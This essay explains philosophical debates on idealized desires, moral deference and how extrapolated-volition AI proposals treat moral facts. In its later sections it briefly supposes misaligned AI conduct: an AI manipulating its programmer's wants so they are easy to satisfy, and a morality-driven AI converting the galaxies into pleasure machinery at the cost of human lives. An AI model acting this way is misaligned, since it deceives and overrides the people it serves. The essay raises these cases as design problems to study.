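The test does assume an independent fact about what each flavor tastes like, but not one about which flavor is best. Sobel thinks information about other options works the same way. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart is attracted to the happy marriage she falsely imagines. Sobel accepts that she wants to marry him in an ordinary sense, but her desire does not respond to what the marriage would actually be like. People recognize this distinction when they get what they wanted and say they didn't "really" want it. Subjectivists think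 that wanting something makes it good for a person, so they have their own reason to check that the person wants the thing itself.

A film prize decided by an audience vote works in a similar way. The votes alone make a film the winner, but the organizers still have a good reason to repair a faulty projector, because people who saw a film with half the picture missing would be voting on something other than the film.

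In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a reply to Sobel, Enoch observes that philosophers who think our responses constitute normative facts, such as facts about what is good or what we have reason to do, rarely let all our actual responses count. They privilege some, and his original challenge was to justify the choice. Someone could press that challenge against Sobel by granting that informed desires fit their objects better and asking why this gives them more authority. After all, some desires are stronger or older than others, and those differences don't obviously give them more authority.

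Sobel's paper already partly answers this. He says that informed desires are better as desires, whether or not they match our views about what benefits people, and that it would be odd to prefer desires that fit their objects less well. This seems to answer the charge of arbitrariness. It does not prove that any desire has authority, but subjectivists assume that some do, and Enoch's original argument was meant to show that subjectivism fails on its own terms.

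### Doing without idealization

Enoch also argues that actual desires are the natural starting point for subjectivists, so any departure from them needs a special reason. Subjectivists want a person's good to engage that person, and Railton warns against an account that would be "intolerably alienating". Enoch thinks this concern is about the actual person, not an imagined adviser.

Sobel replies that people rarely feel alienated from something just because they haven't tried it. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be strange for them to refuse the advice because it might give them a new desire for noodles. Actual desires can be alienating too, as when Harriet wishes she didn't want her co-worker to suffer. If actual desires matter because people feel at home with them, Harriet's sadistic desire should not count.

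Other subjectivists think actual desires are enough. Hubin, for example, counts only what a person actually wants for its own sake. Sobel explains that, on this approach, disappointment with a thing can be a sign that the person never wanted it for its own sake. Enoch thinks Hubin faces a similar challenge, because he too must explain why only some desires count.

Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, defends a simpler subjectivism based on people's basic desires. The usual argument for idealizing uses Williams's example of a man about to drink petrol that he thinks is gin. Reitsma calls him Sippy and argues that his actual desires can explain why he has no good reason to drink it. Sippy wants a gin and tonic, and there isn't one in his glass. An AI could use the facts to work out how to satisfy this desire without asking what a better-informed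 Sippy would want.

Pineapple is harder to explain, because the person who has never tasted it has no desire for it. Hubin could say that they already want to enjoy their food. The philosopher Eden Lin also argues that subjectivists about welfare don't need to idealize. They could instead consider the attitudes a person has in the life where they get the thing. Someone who eats the pineapple likes it, and the woman who marries her sweetheart regrets it, so neither has to be imagined with full information. But like Bykvist's principle, this method would justify taking the drug that leaves its users delighted to lie on a mattress.

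### The red car under orange lights

Marko Jurjako (2024), in *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, rejects Enoch's claim that the natural answer is available only when the facts do not depend on our responses. His counterexample is color. Research on vision gives some reason to doubt that objects have their colors independently of anyone seeing them, as they seem to. Hues form a circle, running from red through yellow, green and blue and back to red, whereas wavelengths form a line from short to long. Different mixtures of wavelengths can also look the same. Some philosophers conclude that being red is a disposition to look red to normal viewers under normal conditions.

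Suppose a car is red only because of how it looks to people, and a woman is looking for her red BMW at night under a parking lot's orange lights. The car doesn't look red, and she might take it for a blue one, so she would do better to look in daylight. Jurjako thinks Enoch has confused two kinds of independence. The car's color must not depend on how it happens to look to her tonight, or she couldn't be wrong about it, but it can still depend on how human beings see. If she later read about the science and changed her mind about what color is, she would have no reason to stop using daylight to check it.

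Jurjako gives a similar account of reasons, on which a fact is a reason for someone to do something if it would dispose them to do it when they are rational. Here too, a person can be wrong about their reasons, and information can bring them closer to the conditions in which their responses determine what those reasons are.

We can adapt Enoch's watch to make the same point. Suppose the time were whatever a certain watch reads when fully charged. If the battery were low, the watch's owner would have good reason to charge it. This explains why someone who accepts an idealizing theory should want more information, but not why the charged reading determines the time. Jurjako suggests an answer for color. Color vision probably helped our ancestors recognize food and mates, which they could do most reliably by day, so it is natural to treat daylight as the normal lighting.

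Jurjako answers that an account of reasons must allow people to be mistaken about what reasons they have. Sippy, for example, wrongly thinks he has a reason to drink from the glass. Removing his false belief about the glass would be enough to correct him, so this answer supports some improvement in his knowledge but not full information. If Reitsma is right, we can explain his mistake without imagining a better-informed Sippy. Sobel's rationale goes further because it also explains why someone with no false beliefs might need to know what an option is like.

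In *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, Jurjako (2026) answers critics who doubt the comparison between reasons and color. Attila Tanyi argues that little changes if colors depend on viewers, but that reasons may lose their authority altogether if they depend on us. Yifan Sun argues that a revised idea of moral reasons should preserve what made the idea worth having, which may be that moral reasons apply to people regardless of what they want. Jurjako replies that most people would still find it reasonable to follow moral rules, because morality helps them live together. That may be true of most people, but it gives Caligula no reason to stop. The worry is smaller for a person's own good. Ruth would be unlikely to stop caring which job suited her if she learned that the answer depended on what she was like.

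Jurjako also questions whether ordinary talk assumes independent values, citing surveys in which people do not clearly treat morality as objective. Sun thinks such surveys are neutral on the question. Jurjako answers that neutrality is enough, because Enoch's objection to Lewis requires that ordinary talk assume independent values.

### What Sobel's rationale supports

Sobel's rationale directly supports telling Ruth that the Singapore office is about to close, because the three-year job she is imagining there doesn't exist. It also supports letting her know what a year of loneliness would be like, because Sobel explicitly includes how an option feels among the facts a person should have. For the same reason, it supports giving Daniel a parent's knowledge. But if he can't have that knowledge without acquiring a parent's values, the rationale doesn't determine which of his values an AI should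 follow.

It is less clear how much Ruth should know about each option. Sobel mentions a different rationale, on which people are more rational the more true beliefs inform their desires. That might justify telling Ruth the boiling point of lead. He sets it aside because subjectivists have usually wanted only an accurate idea of the options, which is less demanding.

Even an accurate idea of an option can include too much. Hubin's diner would lose his appetite for tripe if he thought vividly enough about where it comes from. If an accurate idea of dinner includes this fact about tripe, then he does not desire tripe as it really is, and a meal he would have enjoyed is apparently not good for him. Sobel could avoid this by including only what it would be like to eat the tripe. But that would not help Fred tell a diamond from the glass copy, so deciding which features of an option matter still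 depends on what people already care about.

The rationale needs an extra step to cover facts about the origin of a desire. It directly supports telling Ruth that she would lose interest in Singapore once she made up with her sister, because that is a fact about what her time there would be like. But suppose she would enjoy all three years and already pictures them accurately. Learning that she is going because of the quarrel would then not correct her idea of Singapore. It could still matter if she disapproves of moving abroad to spite someone, as Fred disapproves of killing out of hatred.

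A person's own commitments could supply this step. Dale Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues that the central idea of subjectivism does require idealizing a person's attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists think. He also argues that idealization can play very different roles in a subjectivist theory. It could, for example, bring someone's desires into line with their other commitments, as when Fred gives up his plan to kill Steve.

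In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith describes problems with letting a person's own attitudes decide how to idealize that person. People may be torn about which of their commitments should take priority. They may also have bad ideas about how to form their views, such as never listening to an opponent. Asking what they would think about this if they were better informed would require us to know what counts as an improvement. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting procedure to vote on it using the best procedure.

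Sobel's rationale does not support supplying evaluative facts. Ruth may already have an accurate idea of the hours her sister would spend caring for their father and how her sister would feel about it. Telling Ruth that leaving would be unfair would not improve this picture, which Sobel limits to nonnormative facts. A realist might reply that the unfairness is part of what leaving is like, so Ruth is missing something. But on that view, leaving is unfair whatever anyone would want, and Ruth's informed desires at best track that fact. This is Enoch's natural answer, which subjectivists can't use. Subjectivists who supplied the fact anyway would also face the circularity that Firth avoided by excluding ethical facts.

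### Correcting mistakes about means

A simpler reason to give people information is that it helps them get what they already want. This explains why Sippy should know about the petrol without requiring a theory of value. Carlsmith suspects that idealizing appeals to people partly because they mistake it for this familiar kind of help, which fits Alfred's case but not the others on Carlsmith's list.

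Denny, for example, is about to buy a grand piano instead of giving $10,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation. He already knows the donation would probably save several lives, but he would make it if he imagined more vividly what saving them meant. Cindy tries to raise people's average well-being, but would try to raise the total instead if she learned how strange her view's implications are. Giovanni thinks he must save a drowning child even if it ruins his expensive suit, but that it is permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a child far away. He also thinks there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. If he had to give up one of these three beliefs, he would give up the last.

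Sobel's rationale might cover Denny, who has an incomplete idea of what his money would do. It is less clear that it covers Cindy, because she would learn what her principle implies rather than what an option would be like. It doesn't help with Giovanni, who could know exactly what both children would suffer and how much he would enjoy the suit, and still have to decide which belief to give up.

Carlsmith is sympathetic to a broader argument for full information. If there are no evaluative facts, someone who knows every other fact has "everything that the world can give you" and no longer has to worry that some discovery will prove them wrong. But Carlsmith points out that if the facts people know now can't determine what to want for its own sake, the remaining facts won't either, so Giovanni would still have to choose.

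The argument also doesn't explain why everyone should have full information, whatever they think of it. Carlsmith imagines someone who cares so little about the truth that, given the chance, they would alter their own mind to preserve their illusions and stop asking questions. Sobel could say that this person does not want their options as they really are. But they might understand exactly what they are giving up and still prefer the illusion. An AI that extrapolated their volition from full information would give the truth more importance than they do.

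## Google Morals: learning what is right by being told

Ruth could have an accurate picture of the post in Singapore, and of how her leaving would harm her sister, and still not know whether leaving would be unfair. If there is a fact about this, someone who knew it could tell her. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines a phone app called Google Morals that gives people the correct answers to the moral questions they type in.

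Suppose Google Morals is never wrong. Owen looks up the next train to Leeds on his phone and reads 9:42. Then he asks Google Morals whether it is wrong to eat meat. The answer is yes, with no reasons given, and he believes it. "My phone told me" is a good reply if a friend asks how he knows when the train leaves, but a strange one if she asks why he has given up meat. The philosopher Sarah McGrath draws a similar contrast in an interview on Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast (*Sarah McGrath*). She compares a driver who sensibly turns left because his wife has the better sense of direction with a man who believes eating meat is wrong because his wife told him so, even though it seems fine to him.

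Owen and this husband both rely on moral testimony, meaning someone else's word that something is right or wrong. Philosophers call their cases pure moral deference because they accept the claim only on that word, without grasping the reasons for it. If Owen had instead trusted a biologist who told him that fish feel pain, and had concluded for himself that fishing is wrong, he would have been deferring only about biology. Howell also describes a believer torn between being honest with his parents and honoring them, who asks a priest how to weigh the two. This seems less odd than asking a priest what to value in the first place, because the priest works from values the man already has.

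Howell claims only that it would be better, other things being equal, for Owen to reach the answer without deferring to the app. He does not think Owen should ignore it. People often have to defer to avoid doing wrong, and children could hardly grow up without deferring.

The app is never wrong, so doubts about the source do not explain this. Howell also imagines a man with amnesia who learns that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie. He should probably believe it again. But if he learns that he used to believe abortion was wrong, it seems odd for him to adopt that belief for that reason, even though nobody is trying to deceive him.

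### What Owen lacks

One answer is that Owen knows that eating meat is wrong but does not understand why. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) describes this understanding as six abilities. Owen would have to be able to follow someone's explanation of why eating meat is wrong and explain it in his own words. He would also have to be able to conclude from the reasons that it is wrong, and to identify the reasons once told that it is wrong. The last two abilities are to draw such conclusions and identify such reasons in similar cases, such as eating eggs or wearing leather.

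If eating meat is wrong because animals suffer, someone with these abilities could work out that eating eggs from caged hens is probably wrong too, and that eating oysters may not be. Owen has to look up each case. Hills compares moral understanding to practical skills, which people mostly acquire through practice and can't easily learn by being told.

Hills thinks understanding also affects how much credit people deserve. Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives the right change out of duty with one who does it out of self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him it was right. He means well, but he does not act for the reasons that make it right. Howell replies that someone who learns from a priest that lying is wrong can then tell the truth because lying is wrong, not because the priest said so. That is true, but his reason for telling the truth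 is still not that a lie would hurt the person he is talking to.

Howell doubts that understanding is all that is missing. He imagines Urkel, who has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions. Urkel asks Google Morals whether causing needless pain is bad and reasons flawlessly from the answer. He can explain his conclusions and apply them to new cases, yet pain has never struck him as bad. Ursula, by contrast, reliably does the right thing and has appropriate feelings about it, but she can't explain why it is right and can't follow when others explain it. She lacks most of the abilities on Hills's list, but many people would still rather have her than Urkel as a neighbor.

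Howell concludes that the problem with deferring concerns character. A generous person's beliefs about giving fit together with their feelings, motives and habits, and each strengthens the others. A belief taken from an app may have no such connections. Someone who hears from a good critic that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera may believe it without wanting to hear it. Owen may likewise believe that eating meat is wrong and feel nothing for the animals. If he stops eating meat, he shows that he wants to get moral questions right, which is a virtue, but he does not show compassion.

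Hills answers that intuitions can be just as isolated. A person may "just see" that helping the needy is right yet not care much about it. Trusting a reliable adviser could also be a first step. Owen, for example, might go on to visit a farm and be upset by what he saw. Howell can accept this, because Owen would then no longer hold his belief only on the app's authority.

Paulina Sliwa's *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that Hills's list is too narrow, partly because it can't explain why personal experience matters so much to moral understanding. Sliwa thinks moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and by that standard Ursula seems to have a lot of it.

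### Does the oddity count against moral facts?

McGrath used cases like Owen's to raise a problem for realists in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). If there are moral facts that are hard to discover, some people should be better at discovering them than others, and asking them what is right should be no odder than asking a geographer where Tartu is. Since it does seem odder, perhaps there are no such facts. The oddity would be easy to explain if moral claims only expressed the speaker's values, since believing that eating meat is wrong because your wife thinks so would then be like enjoying olives because she does.

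*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* points out that the problem also affects some non-realists, such as Christine Korsgaard, who thinks that anyone who acts at all is committed to certain moral principles. On her view, the answers to moral questions don't depend on who is asking, so there should be experts on them.

The same paper suggests that deferring seems odd when the other person is no better placed to judge. In the interview, McGrath gives the non-moral example of two people looking out of the same window, where it would be strange for one to ask the other what the weather is like. The husband may be in this position if he knows as much about farming as his wife and reasons just as well. But this doesn't explain why relying on Google Morals seems odd, since it is a better judge than Owen.

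McGrath told Pierson and Gibert that moral deference is no more problematic in principle than deference about physics, and that whatever makes it seem weird is compatible with objective moral facts. This seems right, because if Owen lacks understanding or compassion, he lacks it whether or not the app reports objective facts. The oddity of moral deference is therefore weak evidence against moral realism.

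It is harder to know whom to trust, because we can't test a moral adviser without making moral judgments ourselves, whereas we can test a weather forecaster by waiting for the weather. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) replies that the same is true of eyesight and mathematics. Nobody can check another person's arithmetic without doing or trusting some arithmetic. Sliwa thinks we only need reason to believe that someone is reliable on the question at hand, perhaps because they have judged similar cases well.

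High ratings from users would not be a good enough reason to trust a moral adviser, whether a newspaper columnist, a priest or a chatbot. If a million people rated an adviser's answers as wise and trustworthy, that would show that they liked the answers, not that the answers were correct. In a slave-owning society, advice that approved of slavery might have scored very well.

### Asking a friend about the wedding

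Sliwa thinks peculiar examples have misled philosophers. In a more ordinary one, Tom and Sara are planning their wedding. Sara's parents have offered less than half of the cost, and the couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's wealthier parents for more than Sara's are giving. They already know that Tom's parents would be happy to pay. But the couple would otherwise have to pay the difference themselves, so they don't trust their own judgment and ask a friend. There seems to be nothing wrong with asking.

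A friend may also be better at this kind of judgment. Sliwa compares it to reading X-rays, where a doctor needs to have seen many to tell a harmless blotch from a sign of disease. Someone who grew up with several siblings may have had more practice at recognizing unfairness.

Hills would call this advice rather than testimony, since people who take advice use it to guide their own thinking. Sliwa answers that Tom and Sara may need to avoid more thinking, because after hearing that it would be unfair, they could easily talk themselves out of believing so.

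Sliwa explains the odd cases in other ways. When Sam sees a child drowning, he phones a friend to ask whether he should save the child even though it would ruin his suit. It is alarming that he needs to ask, but since he does, phoning is the best thing he can do. Eleanor accepts a friend's word that eating meat is wrong. The trouble is that sensible people disagree about this, and another friend might have told her the opposite. She would be just as unwise to trust a single expert when experts disagree about whether a painting is a Monet or a fake. In other cases, people ask for advice so that they can blame someone else if things go wrong.

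These explanations cover many examples, but not Owen's. His question is hard, so his ignorance is no disgrace, and he sincerely wants to do what is right. Disagreement doesn't matter either if the app is never wrong. If his reliance on it still seems less than ideal, Hills or Howell has probably identified part of the reason.

David Enoch, who also devised the example of the watch, defends deference more forcefully in *Moral Deference*. He argues that people have a duty to minimize the risk of acting wrongly, at least when other things are equal. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to override a confused patient's refusal of treatment. She expects to get such decisions right seven times in ten, and thinks her colleague gets them right nine times in ten. By her own estimates, she is three times as likely to wrong a patient if she follows her own judgment as if she follows her colleague's.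 Wanting to work out the answer for herself is a poor reason to expose patients to that extra risk.

This is a strong argument, because someone else usually suffers from the mistake. It is compatible with Howell's view, since the doctor can be right to defer even if it would be better not to need to. Enoch also accepts that there is something fishy about moral deference, and traces it to the emotions that normally go with moral judgments. We want people to be moved by what is actually bad, such as an animal's pain, but Owen is moved only by the thought that eating meat is wrong, whatever makes it wrong. Enoch adds that people are uneasy about any moral evidence that doesn't show why an act is wrong, whether it is testimony or a lamp that reliably lights up near wrong acts.

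### Telling the imagined Ruth

Suppose the AI extrapolating Ruth's volition adds one more belief to its model of her: that leaving would be unfair to her sister. What the informed Ruth then wants depends on her other desires. If she wants above all to do what is right, she will stay. Otherwise, she might believe that leaving is unfair and still want to go, though philosophers disagree about whether someone can really know that an act is wrong without being at all moved by it.

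But in that case she would also have wanted to go if the AI had told her that leaving was fair. She is like the obedient agent who wanted whatever we called good, so the AI learns nothing about fairness by consulting her. Her verdict was useful because it drew on her love for her father, her history with her sister and her sense of what she owes them. A belief taken on trust can bypass all of this, just as Howell thinks it bypasses Owen's character.

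Enoch's argument doesn't help here. It gives the actual Ruth a reason to ask someone with better judgment, and perhaps the AI. But if the AI already knows that leaving is unfair, telling an imaginary Ruth and recording her reaction doesn't reduce anyone's risk of doing wrong.

The AI could give her arguments instead. It might ask how she would feel if her sister had moved abroad first and left her to look after their father. It could also present the best case for going, that nobody has to give up a career because a sibling lives nearby. If Ruth found the comparison with her sister convincing, her wish to go might fade, and she would understand why. The AI could do this without knowing whether leaving is unfair.

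However, this relies on a different part of the proposal. Arbital lists considering more arguments separately from having more knowledge, and in the 2004 version considering more arguments fits better under "thought faster". The AI would also need some way to tell good arguments from other things that change people's minds, such as Arbital's example of a rotating pattern of pixels that hacks the viewer's brain. Arbital proposes distinguishing them by the conditions people would themselves endorse. Ruth would presumably reject the pixels, but she might be less sure about a speech that made her cry.

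### The AI's report about cows

Arbital describes a case that looks like Google Morals but works differently. A trustworthy and very intelligent AI tells you that you would not want to eat cows if you thought about it for a while. According to Arbital, this gives you "veridical information" about whether eating cows is right.

The AI's answer is a prediction about you. To make it, the AI needs an accurate model of how you think, but it doesn't need to know any moral facts beforehand. The prediction is also relevant to what is right, because Yudkowsky's theory identifies what is right with what your own extrapolated decision-making would favor. Arbital compares this to counting the grains of sand on a beach. If an AI told you what number you would reach if you could count quickly and without mistakes, you would learn how many grains there are, even though your counting doesn't determine that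 number.

The comparison also explains why drugs can't make murder right. A pill that made you think murdering children was fine would not change what is right, just as a pill that made you miscount would not add sand to the beach. When you say "right", you mean the result of extrapolating the mind you have now, and the first pill would only make you act on something else.

Google Morals would give Owen and his brother the same answer about whether eating cows is wrong. If they instead asked this AI what each would want after further thought, it might tell Owen that he would give up beef and his brother that he would not. On Yudkowsky's theory, each would have learned something about what he means by "right". A robust realist would say that at least one of them would still be wrong after further thought, and that the AI's answers are evidence about whether eating cows is wrong only if the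 brothers' thinking is reliable.

Google Morals would supply a moral belief before the extrapolation, whereas the report about cows describes the extrapolation's result. If the AI gave the imagined Owen that result at the start, it would only be telling him the conclusion it was supposed to find out from him.

The actual Owen would still be deferring if he accepted the AI's report without hearing the arguments. Howell thinks that if people learn what they will believe in the future and adopt the belief early, it is as isolated as one taken from someone else. But the AI's report draws on Owen's own values, as the priest's advice did for the man worried about his parents, and Howell considers this kind of deference less troubling than being told what to value. Owen could also ask the AI which arguments would persuade him, and see whether they do.

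### Rico's coins

Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, proves that, under certain assumptions, nobody can consistently want to learn what is right in every case and also want to learn ordinary facts in every case. Yet it seems obvious that people should want to learn ordinary facts, and Enoch's argument makes it seem equally obvious that they should want to learn what is right.

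Russell's examples concern a disagreement about what it is rational to choose. The ordinary theory, used earlier to score Fred's boxes, weights each outcome's value by its probability. Some philosophers think it can be rational to be more cautious and give extra weight to bad outcomes. In the cautious theory Russell uses, the score is the value of the worst outcome plus each further improvement multiplied by the *square* of the probability of doing at least that well. A coin toss that pays 96 for heads and nothing for tails scores 48 on the ordinary theory, but only (1/2)² × 96 = 24 on the cautious one.

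Rita can take that bet or keep a sticker worth 32 to her. She thinks the two theories are equally likely to be correct, and an oracle offers to tell her which one is. After asking, she would take the bet if the ordinary theory is correct and keep the sticker if the cautious one is. Yet asking is not the best option on either theory. It scores 40 on the ordinary theory, less than taking the bet, and 22 on the cautious theory, the lowest of the three options.

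Russell suggests that this happens because we also use each theory to score the cases in which it is false. We could instead use each theory only for the cases in which it is correct. Asking would then score 48 under the ordinary theory, since Rita would take the bet, and 32 under the cautious theory, since she would take the sticker, for an average of 40. The bet alone averages 36 and the sticker 32, so Rita should ask. Russell proves that anyone who always values learning the correct theory has to follow a rule of this general kind. They must prefer one option to another if it is at least as good under every theory and better under at least one, when each theory is applied on the supposition that it is correct.

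This rule gets Rico into trouble. He too is unsure which theory is correct, and someone offers him a bet on two coin tosses. If he refuses, he receives 23 however the coins land.

| What the bet pays | Both coins heads | First heads, second tails | First coin tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the ordinary theory is correct | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| If the cautious theory is correct | 96 | 0 | 32 |
| Chance of this result | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

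On the ordinary theory, accepting and refusing are equally good. On the cautious theory, Rico has a 3/4 chance of getting at least 32 and a 1/4 chance of getting 64 more than that, so the bet scores:

(3/4)² × 32 + (1/4)² × 64 = 18 + 4 = 22

This is less than 23, so Rico should refuse.

Now suppose Rico can see the first coin before deciding. The bet scores 24 on the cautious theory if the coin lands heads and 32 if it lands tails. Both are more than 23, and the ordinary theory is still indifferent, so he should accept the bet whichever way the coin lands. Rico can work out in advance that he will accept the bet if he looks, and he now thinks accepting is worse than refusing. He should therefore refuse without looking, even though looking is free.

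The conflict arises even if the cautious theory is false, as long as Rico thinks it might be correct. The proof also assumes that people will act as they should on what they learn, and that none of the theories they are considering involves infinite values or incomparable options. It concerns only how information helps people choose, not whether it is worth having for its own sake. Russell finds the conflict puzzling and doesn't say which kind of information should take priority.

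The result may not apply to every moral question. Russell notes that people might value both ordinary facts and information about how good or bad outcomes are without inconsistency. If the question about eating meat comes down to how much an animal's suffering matters, Owen may be able to want both the answer and all the facts about farming. The conflict concerns how to weigh risks, such as whether a small chance of a terrible outcome should count for more than its probability suggests.

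Rico would also have no problem if he knew everything, meaning both coins and the correct theory. He would then accept the bet only when it paid at least 23, so he could never do worse than by refusing. He gets into trouble because he learns only part of this. An AI that could supply every fact would avoid the problem, but one that could supply only some might lead the imagined person to accept a bet they had good reason to refuse, as the first coin does with Rico.

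## If there are moral facts: what extrapolated volition does with them

Fred of the islands would have to answer moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask before he could say how to write a safe AI. If those questions have true answers regardless of what anyone wants, a procedure that consults only people's wants might miss them. Yudkowsky considered this possibility in 2004 and thought it needed no special code. He writes that "you're covered" if the source of all goodness really is the Pnakotic Manuscripts, an imaginary text from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories.

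Yudkowsky means that the AI would extrapolate people's moral thinking along with the rest of their thinking. If there were a moral argument that everyone with an open mind had to accept, the extrapolated people would accept it, and the AI would act on what they then wanted. He doubts that such an argument exists, but the programmers wouldn't have to decide whether it does.

Suppose the Manuscripts exist and forbid eating fish, and that eating fish is wrong whatever anyone thinks. The extrapolated people would still have to find this out. If nothing distinguished the real Manuscripts from a thousand forgeries, no amount of ordinary knowledge or thought would lead them to the right text. They would also have to care, since someone could read the Manuscripts, accept that eating fish is wrong and still want to eat fish. And because the AI acts on what people's extrapolated volitions agree on,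 a few people caring might not be enough.

Yudkowsky imagines that only 20% of people would care about kindness even after extrapolation. The others might approve a rule letting people do anything they like with their own computing power, including creating and torturing innocent minds. He calls this "a real possibility", but he wouldn't let the programmers adjust the procedure to prevent it, because that would impose their own morality on everyone. At most, someone could inspect the result and switch the AI off. The procedure could therefore allow the torture even if it is morally wrong.

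People with opposed beliefs can find the promise attractive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist who both endorse CEV, because each expects better-informed people to adopt his view. But the Taliban member has to assume both that his religion is true and that there are good grounds for believing it. If it were true but nobody could find good grounds for believing it, CEV would not lead people to it.

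### Telling an AI to do what is right

An AI that aimed at what is right, rather than at what people would want, would not need people to care about moral facts. Bostrom argued in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (2006) that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. Bostrom later considers, in *Superintelligence*, telling an AI to do whatever is morally right and leaving it to work out what that is. If it concluded that there were no moral facts, it could fall back on CEV or shut itself down.

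Having the AI do what is morally right would spare the designers several choices that CEV requires, such as whose wishes to include and how much agreement to demand. It would also rule out torturing innocent minds, assuming that is wrong, even if most extrapolated people would allow it. But philosophers don't agree on what "morally right" means, and an AI that misunderstood it might do something terrible. Bostrom thinks this counts less against the proposal than it seems to, because "knew more" and the other phrases in CEV are also very hard to define.

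| Suppose that moral facts | CEV | An AI told to do what is right |
|---|---|---|
| Exist, and informed people would find them and care | Acts on them where people agree | Acts on them |
| Exist, and informed people would find them and not care | Disregards them | Acts on them anyway |
| Exist, but neither people nor the AI could find them | Misses them | Misses them |
| Don't exist | Acts on what people would agree in wanting | Shuts down or falls back on CEV |

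The second row worries Bostrom most. Suppose an act is right only if no other act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then convert every star and planet it could reach into machinery for producing pleasure. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so everyone would probably die. A compromise would let the AI do whatever CEV favored among the morally permissible acts. That leaves people plenty of choice if morality forbids only a few things, such as killing and lying, but hardly any if only the best act is permissible.

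Bostrom would prefer to keep one galaxy, the Milky Way, for humans and other animals and devote the other hundred billion to pleasure. He thinks someone could have this preference and still give morality great weight. The mathematician Haggstrom (2014) disagrees in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*. He argues that the choice affects only the Milky Way, since the other galaxies are the same either way. If it could hold either 10²⁴ thriving people and animals or 10⁴⁵ even happier beings, then on the moral theory in question, choosing the smaller number would be far worse than anything anyone has done. Defending that choice by pointing to the other galaxies would be like excusing a murder because seven billion people are still alive.

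Haggstrom nevertheless shares Bostrom's preference. Many people would take their horror at losing the Milky Way as evidence that the moral theory is false. But if the theory is true and informed people would still want to keep their galaxy, the designers have to choose between what is right and what people want, and knowing more would not settle that choice.

In *Superintelligence 24*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2015) asked whether an objective morality would be relevant if people didn't care about it. One participant doubted that something nobody cared about should be called morality. Another suggested that moral laws might be part of how the world works, so that a yogi could learn to levitate only if he lived a good life. Someone replied by asking whether torture would be moral if torturing people let us levitate. It wouldn't be, so a law of nature can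 give people a reason to follow a rule without making the rule moral. Grace also suggested that people who care about objective morality may not need Bostrom's proposal, because CEV would already lead the AI to investigate what morality requires.

Nobody would have to choose between the proposals if every sufficiently intelligent being discovered the moral facts and acted on them. At sixteen, Yudkowsky thought making an AI powerful enough would also make it good, which he later called a huge blunder. Haggstrom thinks intelligence probably doesn't guarantee moral behavior, but he doesn't rule out that it does.

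### "Right" as the name of a function

Telling an AI to do what is right only works if "right" refers to something. Arbital explains why Yudkowsky came to think that it refers to what a person's own extrapolated thinking would favor. People who say they have no idea what is right still know enough to reject some answers, such as that making as many paperclips as possible is all there is to goodness. They also think that people can be mistaken about what is right, and that dividing a pie unevenly can be unfair even if nobody notices.

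Yudkowsky rejects the idea that these beliefs come from human brains imperfectly detecting an invisible tag on right acts. He argues that there are no such tags, that brains couldn't detect them if there were, and that nobody would have an obvious reason to care about them. He adds that moving a tag onto the murder of children shouldn't be able to make it good. This last point is unfair to most realists, who think that an act's rightness depends on its other features. On their view, nobody could move the tag without changing something else about the murder.

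Yudkowsky's alternative starts with six apples on a table. None of them has a "6" attached to it. The number is the output of a counting function applied to the apples. There are still six when nobody is looking, and people can miscount them. Yudkowsky thinks "right" similarly names the output of a function, though a vastly more complicated one. The function starts from what a person values now, such as life, health and happiness. It also takes in the arguments that might change their mind and the standards they would use to tell a good argument from a trick.

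The person's present mind fixes the function, so a pill that made murder seem fine would not make it right. Otherwise, someone offered the pill could conclude that they had no reason to refuse it, since murder would be fine once they had swallowed it.

Fixing the function also matters for an AI. In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky considers an AI that tries to give its programmer whatever the programmer wants. It would have a motive to make the programmer want something easy to supply, such as iron atoms. Forbidding it to alter the programmer wouldn't work, because even talking to someone alters them. If the target is what the programmer's original mind would favor after extrapolation, a new craving for iron atoms doesn't change the target.

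The philosopher Richard Chappell objected that this theory leaves no room for moral disagreement. Bob says abortion is wrong and Sally says it isn't. If Bob means only that his own morality prohibits abortion, Sally could agree that it does. Yudkowsky answers in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* that Bob can be wrong about what his own morality prohibits. He compares a person's morality to a Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer. A Turing machine with only six states and two symbols can write more than 10¹⁴³⁹ 1s before it halts, but few people could tell that from its description.

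Bob might wrongly believe that fetuses are aware of the outside world. He might have decided what counts as a person while confused about consciousness. His Christian upbringing might still be swaying him, although he now thinks it shouldn't. Or he might believe that right and wrong depend on God's commands, when there is no God. An AI could correct Bob's beliefs about fetuses and about his upbringing without first knowing whether abortion is wrong. The other two corrections may require philosophy as well as facts, but they don't require the AI to tell him whether abortion is wrong.

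If Bob would still condemn abortion after every correction and Sally would still accept it, they are like Owen and his brother, who gave different answers about beef. On this theory, Bob and Sally were using "right" for different functions and never really disagreed. Yudkowsky thinks we should hesitate to say this about other humans, because most of us probably have enough in common for our functions to give similar answers. Even a psychopath might want a pill that would make him care about people. But if that guess is wrong, the theory implies that many moral arguments have been misunderstandings.

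The philosopher G. E. Moore's open-question argument challenges any definition of "good". If "good" meant "what I would want after extrapolation", there would be no point in asking whether what I would want after extrapolation is good, yet people can sensibly ask this. Yudkowsky replies that the two expressions could mean the same thing without this being obvious, just as a child can count apples long before she can define a number.

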